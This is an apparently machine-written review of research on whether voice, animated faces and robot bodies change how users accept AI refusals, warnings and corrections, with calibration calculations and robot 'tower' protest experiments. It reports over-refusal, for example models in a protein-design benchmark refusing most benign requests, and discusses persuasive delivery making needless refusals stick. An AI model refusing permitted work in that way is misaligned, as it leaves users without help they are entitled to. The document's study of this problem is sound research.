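# How voice, face and embodiment change whether users accept an AI's refusals and warnings

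## Refusals, warnings and the forms in which an AI can deliver them

Artificial intelligence systems reach people as text in a chat window, synthetic speech, animated faces on screens and physical robots. In any of these forms, a system may decline a request, warn of a hazard, admit doubt about an answer or correct an error. Tests of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly examine such messages in writing. Robotics researchers have long studied whether people respond differently to a machine that has a body. In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) reviewed 65 studies of embodiment published between 2003 and 2017. These studies test what they call the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that a physical body measurably affects how a social exchange goes and how people perceive it.

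The two lines of work overlap now that language models can speak. A speech model is a language model that takes in or produces audio, either directly or through transcription and synthetic speech. The practical questions for such systems are whether the form of a refusal or warning changes what people do, and whether it does so in the right cases. Machines sometimes refuse harmless requests and warn of hazards that do not exist, and a form of delivery that makes people heed every message makes them heed these mistaken ones too.

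### One warning in five forms

Suppose someone cleaning a bathroom asks an assistant about combining bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, and it answers that the two give off a toxic gas together and must be kept apart. In text, the answer stays on the screen, where the person can reread it, skim it or paste part of it into a search engine. A synthetic voice adds tone, stress and timing, and it can reach someone who is looking at the bucket. A speaking screen character (also called a virtual agent or avatar) adds gaze and facial expression. A robot on video adds a body that can gesture from another place. A copresent robot, meaning one in the same room as the person, can also move closer and point at the bottle. Embodiment means the visible form through which a system acts, from an animated face to a robot. Usage varies between papers. Deng and colleagues call sharing a room "colocation"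 and say that virtual agents can be copresent too.

These forms can be compared using eight properties that Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, listed for media between people: copresence (the parties share their surroundings), visibility, audibility, cotemporality (a message arrives as its sender produces it), simultaneity (both can send at once), sequentiality (turns stay in order), reviewability (the receiver can go back over the message) and revisability (the sender can edit it first). On their account, typed conversation has reviewability but not audibility, and the reverse is true of the telephone. A video call adds visibility to what the telephone offers, and a face-to-face meeting adds copresence.

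Applied to machines, the list shows that users can no longer reread the message once the first step, from text to voice, is taken, and that adding a face or a body doesn't change this. The gains come gradually. The list also explains why laboratories film robots. If the filmed robot speaks and moves like the one in the room, the main remaining difference is copresence.

Being unable to reread matters more for some messages than others. Clark and Brennan thought listening was generally easier than reading, but that complicated instructions or abstract arguments may be easier to read. A refusal with two reasons and an exception loses more by being spoken than a shouted "stop" does. *Media, tasks, and communication processes* sets out media synchronicity theory, which similarly holds that less synchronous media should work better for conveying information, and more synchronous media for converging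 on a shared understanding. A pause also means different things in text and speech. Before a typed answer it is lag, whereas Clark and Brennan point out that listeners in live conversation read meaning into even a brief gap.

Checking a spoken answer is harder still. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a paper on an audio and touch map for blind and low-vision readers, describes how people who have only a spoken answer must check it using another sense, device or person, and by then the answer is gone. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an analysis of 489,283 logged exchanges with chatbots, distinguishes phrases that only suggest authority, such as a mention of an official notice, from a link to the notice itself. A voice system can speak the phrase, but it needs a screen to provide the link. However, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser,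 Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites an industry survey in which fewer than one in three users regularly verified AI-generated content, so the missing link may matter less in practice than in theory.

### Four kinds of message

A refusal is a machine's statement that it will not, or would rather not, do what someone asked. If the user can override the objection, it is a protest. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of the wording of written refusals, distinguishes flat negation ("I can't help with that") from indirect forms ("I don't feel comfortable"). It also lists apologies, offers of other help and reminders that the speaker is only an AI.

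It is not settled which refusals should be final. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by their grounds. A user cannot override a refusal of an impossible request, such as one for a sandwich in a house without food, and should not override a refusal that protects bystanders. A user should be able to override a refusal on legal or ethical grounds if they understand the violation and accept liability for it. The paper treats refusals that protect only the user in two ways. Its summary table lets the user override them, but in its example of a robot guide dog that refuses to obey "go" because a driver is running a red light, the owner should not be able to override the refusal.

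A person accepts a refusal if they do not press the machine, override it or seek the same thing elsewhere. Researchers can observe pressing and overriding far more easily than seeking elsewhere. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied logs of text chatbots, using the fact that a model given near-identical prompts will sometimes refuse and sometimes answer. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and user pool that he could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In another combination, made up of GPT-3.5 users with many risky prompts, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal retried or escalated the request. Users who sent those messages had not accepted the refusal. Users who left may have accepted it or may have opened a rival chatbot, but the logs do not record what they did next.

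In a warning, an AI names a hazard and asks the person to act or refrain from acting. Here, accepting a warning means complying with it, for example by keeping the bottles apart or leaving the building. A person who agrees that the danger is real but carries on anyway has not accepted the warning.

Users who take an AI's expression of uncertainty seriously rely less on the doubtful answer, perhaps by checking it or by keeping to an earlier view. An expression of uncertainty should therefore prompt users to consult a second source, although doing so after a refusal can be a way around it. Researchers who count how often people go elsewhere would need to know which message each person had received.

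A correction replaces an earlier answer, given by either the machine or the person, with a new one. People accept a correction when they use the new answer in their own decision. Someone who thanks the system but submits the old answer has rejected the correction.

### Measuring acceptance

For answers and corrections, the relevant behaviour is reliance, which means adopting a system's answer or advice in one's own decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual measures. Advice acceptance is the share of advice that people follow. The switch fraction is how often people change to the system's answer after first giving a different one. Weight of advice, which suits numerical estimates, is how far a person moves toward the advice as a fraction of the initial gap. For example, a person who starts at 100, hears 200 and settles on 150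 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

The last two measures require the person to answer before receiving the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses this two-stage design, which shows whether the advice changed the person's mind or merely matched what they already thought. However, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many real decisions include no such guess. For example, people rarely write down a plan before an alarm sounds.

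Many studies instead measure how much participants liked or trusted the machine. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of human-robot research, found that 26.5% of the articles used questions written for their own application, while 23.5% combined several kinds of measure. Even established scales measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used one scale on which participants estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and another that includes an item on whether the robot's movement made them uneasy, so a robot could easily score well on one and badly on the other.

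The larger problem is that people's trust in AI does not always match their behaviour. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study with students, found that they trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because asking a person had social drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues argue more generally that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision. A person's trust can also vary with the stakes. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues reported trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake would be harmless and at 70 to 80% when the answer had to be right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, meaning only when its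 advice is correct.

Some researchers replace the questionnaire with a game. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants received 100 points worth real money and chose how many to send to an AI, which got triple the amount and decided how much to return. The game is better evidence than a rating because it records behaviour. But it measures willingness to take a financial risk on a machine, and someone who sends the AI many points might still ignore its smoke warning.

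Measuring behaviour alone is not enough either, because some messages should not be accepted. An over-refusal rejects a request that was harmless or answerable. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026. The prompts came in matched sets of three that kept the task the same and changed only the target: a benign human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from an organism or toxin with recognised potential for misuse. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Since a third of the prompts were benign, Kimi K2.6, the model that refused most often, must have refused more than four in five of the benign ones. If a warm voice persuaded a biologist to accept those refusals without complaint, the acceptance rate would rise and legitimate work would stop.

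### Calibration, with a worked example

Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance follows whether the system is right. Overreliance is the adoption of advice that is wrong. Three numbers are enough to put both into a formula. Let *q* be the share of messages that are right, *a* the share of right messages that people accept, and *b* the share of wrong messages that they accept. The proper response to a right message is to accept it and to a wrong one is to decline it, so

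rate of proper responses = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

Schoeffer and colleagues count correct decisions about advice in the same way, by adding the right recommendations people follow to the wrong ones they override. The numbers below are invented to compare a text message with two voices. One voice raises acceptance of all messages by 15 percentage points, and the other helps people tell good messages from bad.

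| Form | Right messages accepted (*a*) | Wrong messages accepted (*b*) | Proper responses at *q* = 0.9 | Proper responses at *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70% | 40% | 69% | 66% |
| Voice that raises both | 85% | 55% | 81% | 69% |
| Voice that aids discrimination | 80% | 30% | 79% | 76% |

For text at *q* = 0.9, the sum is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.69. At that *q*, where the system is nearly always right, the persuasive voice scores 12 points higher than text and 2 points higher than the discriminating voice. At *q* = 0.6, it scores only 3 points higher than text and well below the discriminating voice. The two voices score the same at a *q* of about 0.83.

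If a share *q* of messages are right, and acceptance of right and wrong messages both rise by an amount *d*, the rate of proper responses changes by *qd* − (1 − *q*)*d* = (2*q* − 1)*d*. This is positive only when *q* exceeds one half. At *q* = 0.4, the persuasive voice would lower the rate of proper responses by 3 points compared with text.

This treats the two errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. Let *M* be the harm of ignoring a right message and *W* the harm of obeying a wrong one. A uniform rise in acceptance reduces total harm when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*. The rise therefore does net harm only if *W* is more than nine times *M* at *q* = 0.9, or more than one and a half times *M* at *q* = 0.6. With fire alarms, *M* is so large that a more compelling alarm can be worth having even if most alarms are false. With refusals of urgent medical information, *W* can be so large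 that more compelling refusals do net harm even if most refusals are right.

The difference *a* − *b* does not depend on *q*. It is 30 points for text, 30 for the persuasive voice and 50 for the discriminating voice. Weidener and colleagues similarly score models by subtracting the refusal rate on benign prompts from the rate on prompts with potential for misuse. Grok 4.20 ranked first on that score but only seventh on overall refusal rate. People whose acceptance rate matches a system's accuracy may also be failing to distinguish its right messages from its wrong ones. Someone who accepts a random 90% of the messages from a system that is right 90% of the time looks calibrated on average but responds correctly only 82% of the time, while accepting every message would be correct 90% of the time.

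*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows the persuasive pattern with richer displays instead of a voice. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. Participants with the fuller display followed right advice more often (77.4% versus 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%). Their accuracy was still higher, at 66.9% versus 61.8%, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Accuracy alone would therefore have suggested that the fuller display improved discernment, but the gap *a* − *b* barely moved, from about 12 points to 13. Following the AI every time would have scored 75%.

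### Recurring flaws in the studies

A common gap in experimental design is that every warning is correct. Such an experiment measures *a* but not *b*, so it can show that a voice or a robot is more persuasive, but not that anyone is better off.

Other weaknesses are specific to studies of machines with voices and bodies. In many robot studies, a hidden operator chooses the robot's words or movements while the participant believes the robot is acting alone, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The operator follows the conversation and times each reply as a person would, so the study lacks the mishearings and awkward delays of a working product. Running the robot without help removes that problem but is laborious. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* did so, but with only a pilot-sized sample. Many participants are also meeting a robot for the first time, in a session that lasts only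 minutes, so any extra attention or politeness may be due to novelty. People might respond differently to a robot that has objected to something every day for six months.

Small studies can't measure these effects precisely. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference between 50% and 70% compliance has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Mishra and colleagues had 60 people in each of four groups and 16 decisions from each person, but even they could reliably detect a difference in accuracy between any two of the groups only if it was about 6 points or more. A null result from a small study comparing voice with text is therefore weak evidence that the two have the same effect.

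Finally, researchers often change the voice and the wording together. A spoken refusal tends to be shorter than a written one, or to include a "sorry" that the text lacked, and a speech model may word its refusals differently from its text-only counterpart. Any difference in users' behaviour could then come from the voice or the wording. Kireyev acknowledges that his data similarly cannot separate the effect of refusing from the effect of how the refusal is delivered. For one version of GPT-4, terse refusals lowered the chance of a further message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. He did not set out to test that gap, but if length alone can matter so much in text, a fair comparison of forms has to keep the wording the same.

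## Theories of how voice, face and body affect acceptance

Six theories could explain why the same words might have a different effect when a voice, a face or a robot delivers them. Most predate language models and concern computers or persuasion in general, so many of the predictions about AI refusals and warnings are inferences from the original work.

### Treating machines as social beings

In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed that people apply to computers the social rules they use with each other, an idea that became known as "computers are social actors". In the best-known experiment on this idea, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on a different machine or on paper, much as they might spare the feelings of a person who asked. *The Media Equation* (Reeves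 and Nass, 1996) argued that such responses are common, occur in everyone and do not require fancy equipment. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) added that people apply the rules mindlessly.

Speech should strengthen the effect. For nearly all of human history, anything that talked was a person, so on this account hearing speech prompts people to respond as they would to one. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, built on this idea by ranking social cues. Any one primary cue is enough to evoke a social response. These cues include a face, eye gaze, gesture, a humanlike shape and a human-sounding voice, even if synthetic. Secondary cues are weaker and include language itself and a machine-sounding voice. A current speech model's voice would therefore count as a primary cue, and the flat synthetic speech of older systems as a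 secondary one.

People usually stop asking when someone says no, and they tend to look up when someone shouts a warning. The theory therefore suggests that a human-sounding voice will make both refusals and warnings more effective than text. But people have many social rules, and the theory doesn't specify which one they will apply. For example, someone who accepts a "no refunds" sign may argue with a shop assistant who says the same thing. Lombard and Xu similarly object that the original theory lacked explicit propositions for researchers to test, and they offer nine of their own. They also think responsiveness alone should be enough to trigger social responses. If so, a text chatbot already triggers some social responses, so a study that finds no gain from adding a voice would not refute the theory.

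Social presence is the feeling of being with another social being. The more strongly people feel it, the harder a message should be to ignore. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments and found that robots were more persuasive in the same room than on a screen, whether the screen showed a video of the robot or an animated equivalent. People did not respond differently to filmed robots and animated characters. Li concluded that physical presence matters, rather than having a physical body. The survey compared the direction of effects, so it does not show how large the advantage is.

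On this theory, people should override a refusal from a robot in the room less often than the same refusal on a screen, because defying someone who is physically present is awkward. Presence should also make warnings more effective. People have to notice a warning, understand it and then obey it, and presence most obviously helps them notice it.

Social presence may not be a single feeling, however. Skalski and Tamborini (2005), in *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion*, asked 152 students how closely they had attended to a speaker and how much he had seemed to be in the room with them. The two scores correlated at only 0.25, although the researchers had expected to combine them into one measure. They suggest that the weak correlation may be partly due to low scores on the second question. Even so, a robot could hold people's attention without feeling like company, and attention alone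 might be enough for them to accept a warning but not a refusal.

### Liking the source and understanding the message

Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly studied the channel itself, comparing print, audio and video. The reasoning appears in full in a thesis that Eagly supervised, Chaiken (1975), *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*. It adopts a model by the psychologist William McGuire:

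probability of opinion change = probability of reception × probability of yielding.

Reception means focusing on the message and understanding it, and yielding means then accepting it. Chaiken argued that print is best for reception, because readers set their own pace and can reread. Video should be best for yielding, with audio second, because tone and expression can improve the speaker's image and distract people from finding faults.

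Speech can persuade more people than text when a message is easy, but fewer when it is difficult, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, among people who understand a message, 50% of readers and 70% of listeners change their minds. If 90% of people understand an easy message in either form, it persuades 45% of all readers and 63% of all listeners. If 80% of readers but only 50% of listeners understand a difficult message, the figures are 40% and 35%.

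Chaiken tested this on 252 students, who received a law student's argument that a company need not compensate its workers for a lost Christmas bonus. The easy and difficult versions made the same points, but the difficult one used longer sentences and rarer words. With the easy version, opinions shifted by 4.78 points on a 15-point scale after video, 3.75 after audio and 2.94 after print. With the difficult version, they shifted by 4.73 points after print, 3.02 after video and 2.32 after audio. The overall reversal was statistically strong. However, when two media were compared at the same level of difficulty, only the difference between print and audio for the difficult message passed the thesis's stricter test.

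The evidence for an effect on reception is stronger than the evidence for an effect on yielding. Readers recalled 2.37 of the three arguments on average, compared with 1.98 for listeners and 1.92 for viewers. But the three groups produced similar numbers of counterarguments, and an actor's confident delivery did not persuade significantly more than a hesitant one. Readers also rated the law student as more expert than listeners or viewers did, which counts against the assumption that a voice adds authority.

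In Chaiken and Eagly's 1983 experiment, as Skalski and Tamborini recount it, a likable speaker was more persuasive on audio or video than in print, while an unlikable speaker was more persuasive in print. Chaiken and Eagly proposed that sound and pictures draw more attention to the speaker, so people's feelings about the speaker affect persuasion more. A voice should therefore make people more likely to accept refusals and warnings from an assistant they like, and less likely to accept them from one that has annoyed them with needless refusals.

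Skalski and Tamborini's own experiment was a partial retest. Students learned that a speaker had praised or disparaged their university, then read his speech in favour of a new university timetable or watched it on a 10-, 20- or 50-inch screen. Students who felt that the liked speaker was in the room had more favourable thoughts about his argument, while those who felt the same about the disliked speaker had fewer (path coefficients of 0.31 and −0.25, where 0 means no relationship). That fits the theory, since the argument was identical. However, more vivid presentation drew attention to the liked speaker without making him feel more present, and his rating for being "pleasing" fell from 9.85 out of 15 in print to 7.47 on the largest screen. One participant complained about the bags under his eyes. An animated face could likewise have irritating features that users would not see in text.

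Corston and Colman (1997), in *Modality of Communication and Recall of Health-Related Information*, gave 108 students an identically worded health warning and found that they recalled less of it from video than from audio or print. A talking head may therefore interfere with understanding even where a voice alone does not. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* found that the channel changes how much a powerful or powerless speaking style affects people's attitudes toward a recommendation. This matters for admissions of doubt because they tend to sound hesitant.

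The theory predicts that users will more readily accept a short refusal from a well-liked assistant if it is spoken, and a refusal with several conditions if it is written. Likewise, a short warning such as "Don't touch that" should work better in speech, and instructions for handling a chemical spill should work better in writing.

Chaiken's thesis describes two experiments relevant to trust calibration. In one, from 1935, people more often claimed to know made-up words when they heard them than when they read them. In the other, from 1968, judges who watched an interview were worse at spotting deception than judges who only listened or read a transcript. If the same holds for AI systems, a voice or a face will make people more likely to accept wrong messages.

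### Threats to freedom and to face

Reactance is the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. In Jack Brehm's 1966 theory, people may want an option more once someone has taken it away. Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010) reported in *The Dominant Robot* that threatening robots also cause reactance, especially when the robot's goals conflict with the user's. Refusals almost always involve such a conflict, because the user wants something done that the machine won't do, but warnings usually don't, because the user wants to avoid harm too.

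The theory also predicts that advice accompanied by a picture or film of a robot should provoke more reactance than the same advice in text. More social cues make an exchange feel more social, and people may resent control by someone more than control by a tool. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) compared an artificial agent that was not a robot, a robot with a speaking face and blinking eyes, and a robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with feeling. The results suggested that more social cues cause more reactance, particularly when users feel involved in the task. However, people who feel reactance may still comply, as when someone resents a smoke warning but leaves the building.

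When a more social agent refuses a request, people are predicted to ask again and try to get around the refusal more often. The effect should be weaker for warnings, unless they sound like orders or interrupt something the person badly wants to do.

*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) explains politeness theory in terms of "face", the public self-image that people want to protect. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of what one wants, and negative face is the wish to act without hindrance. A refusal can threaten both, since it blocks what the person wanted to do and, if the grounds are moral, implies that they should not have wanted it. How serious the threat is depends on power, social distance and the size of the imposition.

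Briggs and colleagues expected a robot's refusal to work best when its harshness roughly matched how wrong the request was. They showed 58 people videos in which a player asked a robot either for a hint in a board game or to check an absent player's wallet for money. The robot either mildly questioned whether the player should be asking or rebuked the player by calling the request wrong. Its likability clearly fell only when it rebuked the player who wanted a hint. Viewers also found that rebuke too harsh, and weaker evidence suggested that they found the mild reply about the wallet not harsh enough. Designers who want a robot to stay likable should probably choose the milder refusal when in doubt.

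That experiment tested wording, and its participants watched someone else receive the refusal. It had no text condition, so it could not show whether a refusal threatens face more when it comes from a robot. The prediction that it does depends on people treating machines as social beings. A robot that looks up and says "you shouldn't ask me that" in front of a friend could be embarrassing in a way that a "file not found" message is not. Blunt refusals should therefore do more damage when an agent seems more social. Blunt warnings should do little damage, because people excuse bluntness in an emergency. A warning that implies incompetence, such as telling a chef that the knife is sharp, might still offend.

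Reactance theory and politeness theory make many of the same predictions, but their predictions differ for a courteous refusal that the user cannot override. Politeness theory implies that courtesy should remove much of the user's resistance, while reactance theory implies that much of it will remain because the user still can't have what they asked for.

### Letting the reasons do the work

The justification hypothesis holds that people respond mainly to the reason a machine gives, and that the channel matters little. Briggs and colleagues list five kinds of reasons a robot might reject an order: it does not know how, it is physically unable, it has something more pressing to do, its role does not oblige it to obey this person, or the act would violate a norm. Each reason lets the person respond differently. For example, they can wait if they learn that the robot is busy, or drop the order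 if they learn that it would damage a colleague's work.

The main evidence is that a robot's protests dissuaded some people from having it knock down a tower of cans, whether it spoke or used text and whether or not it was humanoid. But this does not show that the protests were equally effective in each condition.

Research on persuasion gives the hypothesis some indirect support. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) describes an experiment in which students read a message containing either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable source. Students who expected to discuss the topic afterward changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than two, and the source's likability made no difference to them. A user whose request has just been refused probably cares about the topic, so they may weigh the AI's reasons and pay little attention to its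 voice.

If the hypothesis is right, a refusal or warning with the same reason will be equally effective in every form, and removing the reason will weaken it in every form. People who weigh reasons may also be better calibrated, since they could reject bad ones, but only if they can recognize them. A language model can give a fluent reason for a needless refusal, and a user who knows little about the subject may find it convincing.

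### Where the predictions conflict

The theories disagree most about refusals by a physically present robot. Suppose someone asks a household robot to disconnect a smoke alarm that keeps going off, and it declines. Social presence theory predicts that the person will find it awkward to insist, while reactance theory predicts that they will be more annoyed and more determined to get their way than if an app had refused.

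Both could be right about different behaviour. The person might stop arguing with the robot, wait until it has left the kitchen and then take the battery out. Researchers who counted only repeated orders would record this as an accepted refusal, but they would see that it wasn't if they followed the person for another hour. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how much presence helps people accept refusals.

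The theories also differ on how people who care a lot about the task will respond. Chaiken's 1980 result suggests that they judge the arguments rather than the source, so a face or a voice should matter less to them. The 2018 robot experiment suggests that social cues provoke more reactance in them. Chaiken measured opinions after reading, while the robot experiment measured resistance to a speaking agent, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a study of refusals would need to vary how much users want what they are asking for.

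The theories also differ on how to deliver a long explanation. Social presence theory suggests that the robot should deliver it, while modality theory suggests writing it down. The strict form of the justification hypothesis implies that the choice makes no difference, but a softer version, in which reasons matter only if people understand them, would also support writing. One compromise is for the robot to say "stop" and put the explanation on a screen, although none of these theories predicts how well the combination would work.

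The theories' predictions differ less for short, urgent warnings. Speech and presence should help people notice them, and neither reactance nor politeness theory gives much reason to expect a backlash. Together, the theories imply that making an agent more social will increase acceptance of its warnings more than acceptance of its refusals. An experiment could test this by having the same robot deliver both and comparing each with a matched text version.

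Under the social-actor and presence theories, a voice, face or body could make people more likely to accept false warnings and needless refusals as well as justified ones. Deng and colleagues caution that the quality that makes a robot engaging can also lead to undesirable influence.

| Theory | Predicted effect on refusals | Predicted effect on warnings | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
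| Computers as social actors | People accept more refusals from a human-sounding voice or a face than from text | People heed more warnings from a voice or a face | Adding a human-sounding voice or a face to a plain, unresponsive text message changes nothing |
| Social presence | People override a copresent robot less often than a robot on a screen | People notice and obey a copresent robot more often | A filmed robot has as much influence as the same robot in the room |
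| Communication modality | Voice and video help a liked system and hurt a disliked one; complicated refusals work better in writing | Simple warnings gain from voice; complicated ones work better in writing | Voice helps liked and disliked systems equally, or listeners understand difficult messages as well as readers do |
| Reactance | A more social agent provokes more retries and workarounds | Little harm, unless the warning sounds like an order | Resistance to a commanding refusal stays the same as social cues increase |
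| Politeness | Blunt refusals do more damage when the agent seems more social | Little harm in an emergency; some if the warning implies incompetence | Bluntness does as much damage in plain text as from a robot |
| Justification | The same reason works equally well in every form | The same reason works equally well in every form | Form changes behaviour when the reason stays the same, or removing the reason makes no difference |

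## Laboratory experiments in which robots object to orders

The theories disagree most about a robot that objects to a person in the same room. Researchers tested this case at Tufts University with towers of drink cans and at the University of Duisburg-Essen with an off switch. In both sets of experiments, people could eventually get their way, so the robots' objections were protests rather than strict refusals. Much of the research on how a robot should word an objection comes from the Colorado School of Mines and relies on ratings by onlookers.

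### The tower experiment

Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, asked students to give spoken commands to a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Three towers of cans stood in the room, one red, one yellow and one blue. Participants had to have the robot knock down at least one tower, and were told that knocking down more would test it more fully.

Before the task, the experimenter left the room on a pretext. The Nao then placed the last can on the red tower, raised its arms in triumph and told the participant it was very proud of the tower, which had taken a long time to build. When the experimenter came back and moved the Nao to the centre of the room, the robot asked people to be careful around its tower.

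For the control group, the robot knocked down any tower on command. For the protest group, it objected to knocking down the red one, and its response depended on how often the person had given that order:

1. After the first order, it pointed out that it had just built the tower.
2. After the second, it said that it had worked really hard on it.
3. After the third, it said "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made sobbing noises.
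4. After the fourth, it walked slowly to the tower with its head down, and it sobbed again around the moment the tower fell.

A hidden experimenter controlled the robot throughout. If a participant sent the robot to another tower late in the sequence, the script went back to the second stage, so anyone who returned to the red tower heard at least one more objection. Participants were not told in the instructions that the robot would obey the fourth order.

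All ten people in the control group had the robot knock down the red tower, compared with six of the ten who heard it protest. Briggs and Scheutz reported this difference as significant (p = 0.043), but their test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give 0.087. In later experiments, eight of another 13 students left the tower standing after the same protest, as did seven of 14 in a variant with a second robot. Combining the experiments strengthens the evidence, since 19 of 37 people (51%) left the tower standing after a protest and none of ten did without one (two-sided p of about 0.003). However, the later experiments had no control groups of their own.

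The protest also affected people who went on to knock the tower down. In the first experiment, eight of the ten people who faced the protest sent the robot to another tower for a while, and the other two had saved the red tower for last. Some participants bargained, for example by offering to help rebuild the tower. One rebuilt the yellow tower in front of the red one, hoping to trick the robot into toppling both, which is the sort of workaround reactance theory predicts.

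Participants whose robot protested were less comfortable giving the order (5.0 on a 9-point scale, against 8.5 in the control group). However, those who insisted did not report significantly less discomfort than those who desisted, so discomfort alone doesn't explain who gave in. Participants also rated the robot's comprehension higher when it objected (7.9 out of 9) than when it obeyed (4.1), although the briefing sheet listed the same four commands for everyone.

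Participants lost almost nothing by sparing the tower, since the task was complete once any tower had fallen. Briggs and Scheutz doubted that many people would have left it standing if offered a sizable payment for knocking down all three. The 51% is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to the rate at which a protest would work on people with a strong reason to insist.

### Changing the builder and the body

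People might have spared the tower to avoid hurting its builder. In one variant, one Nao built the tower while a second watched and celebrated. The experimenter then removed the builder, leaving the onlooker to take the orders and protest in the third person ("But Nao-7 worked really hard on it!"). Half the participants spared the tower, compared with eight of 13 when the builder spoke for itself. Briggs and Scheutz concluded that the protest itself matters more than who has been wronged. But the 12-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of about ±37 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a large effect.

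*Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) then varied the protesting robot's body. A Nao again built the tower, but the robot that took the orders was either another Nao or an iRobot Create, a wheeled robot modified to be about as tall as a Nao. Four of 13 people desisted when the Nao protested, and three of 14 did when the Create protested (p = 0.45). The difference of 9 percentage points in favour of the Nao has a 95% interval from about −24 to +42 points. The result is compatible with a humanoid body making no difference or more than doubling the share of people who desist.

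The participants with the wheeled robot had also just watched a humanoid build the tower and say it was proud of it. The experiment therefore tested the effect of the objecting robot's appearance, but the supposed victim was humanoid in both groups. It can't show how people would respond to a wheeled robot pleading for its own work.

The participants' answers suggest that their view of the robot's duties mattered. When asked whether the robot was "supposed to" knock down the red tower, people who spared it averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (no) to 9 (yes), and those who insisted averaged 7.7. They answered after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. Of the six people who explained why they had stopped, five mentioned the robot's distress or their own unease. The sixth wrote, "I doubted that it would ever knock down the red tower." That person had mistaken the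 robot's protest for a refusal and stopped because insisting seemed pointless.

### Spoken and written protests

*When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, 2015) reports the comparison most relevant to speech models. The researchers repeated the tower task with a Nao that protested either aloud or in writing on a laptop screen in the room. In both conditions, the robot used the same words, knelt and lowered its head. In the written condition, the laptop beeped to draw attention to each message, and a crying emoticon replaced the sobs.

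The researchers recruited 53 students and discarded the data from 11 because of technical faults, which left 21 in each group. Setting up the laptop took work, so they alternated the conditions by day instead of assigning each person at random. Anything else that differed between the days, such as who signed up or how well the robot was working, could have affected the result.

Eight of the 21 people who heard the protest (38%) left the tower standing, as did 11 of the 21 who read it (52%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.536).

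| Experiment | Protest | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|
| Briggs and Scheutz, first | None | 0 of 10 |
| Briggs and Scheutz, first | Spoken, by the builder | 4 of 10 |
| Briggs and Scheutz, second | Spoken, by the builder | 8 of 13 |
| Briggs and Scheutz, third | Spoken, by another Nao | 7 of 14 |
| *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* | Spoken, by another Nao | 4 of 13 |
| *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* | Spoken, by a wheeled robot | 3 of 14 |
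| *When Robots Object* | Spoken, by the builder | 8 of 21 |
| *When Robots Object* | Written, by the builder | 11 of 21 |

The paper's conclusion about speech contradicts its published counts. Briggs and colleagues wrote, based on a Bayesian estimate of the difference between the groups, that speech most likely "induces slightly more hesitancy". But 62% of participants who heard the protest knocked the tower down, compared with 48% of those who read it. The estimate was negative, and Briggs and colleagues interpreted it as the share of listeners who knocked the tower down minus the share of readers who did. On the published counts, that difference is positive. One possible explanation is that the analysis coded sparing the tower as 1 and knocking it down as 0, which would reverse the sign.

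The counts don't establish that writing works better, either. The gap in favour of writing is 52.4% − 38.1% = 14.3 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.381 × 0.619 / 21 + 0.524 × 0.476 / 21) ≈ 0.152,

or 15.2 points. The 95% interval is 14.3 ± 1.96 × 15.2, or roughly −16 to +44 points. Speech could be better than writing by 16 points, or writing could be better than speech by 44. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 14 points, researchers would need about 190 people in each group, nine times as many as took part.

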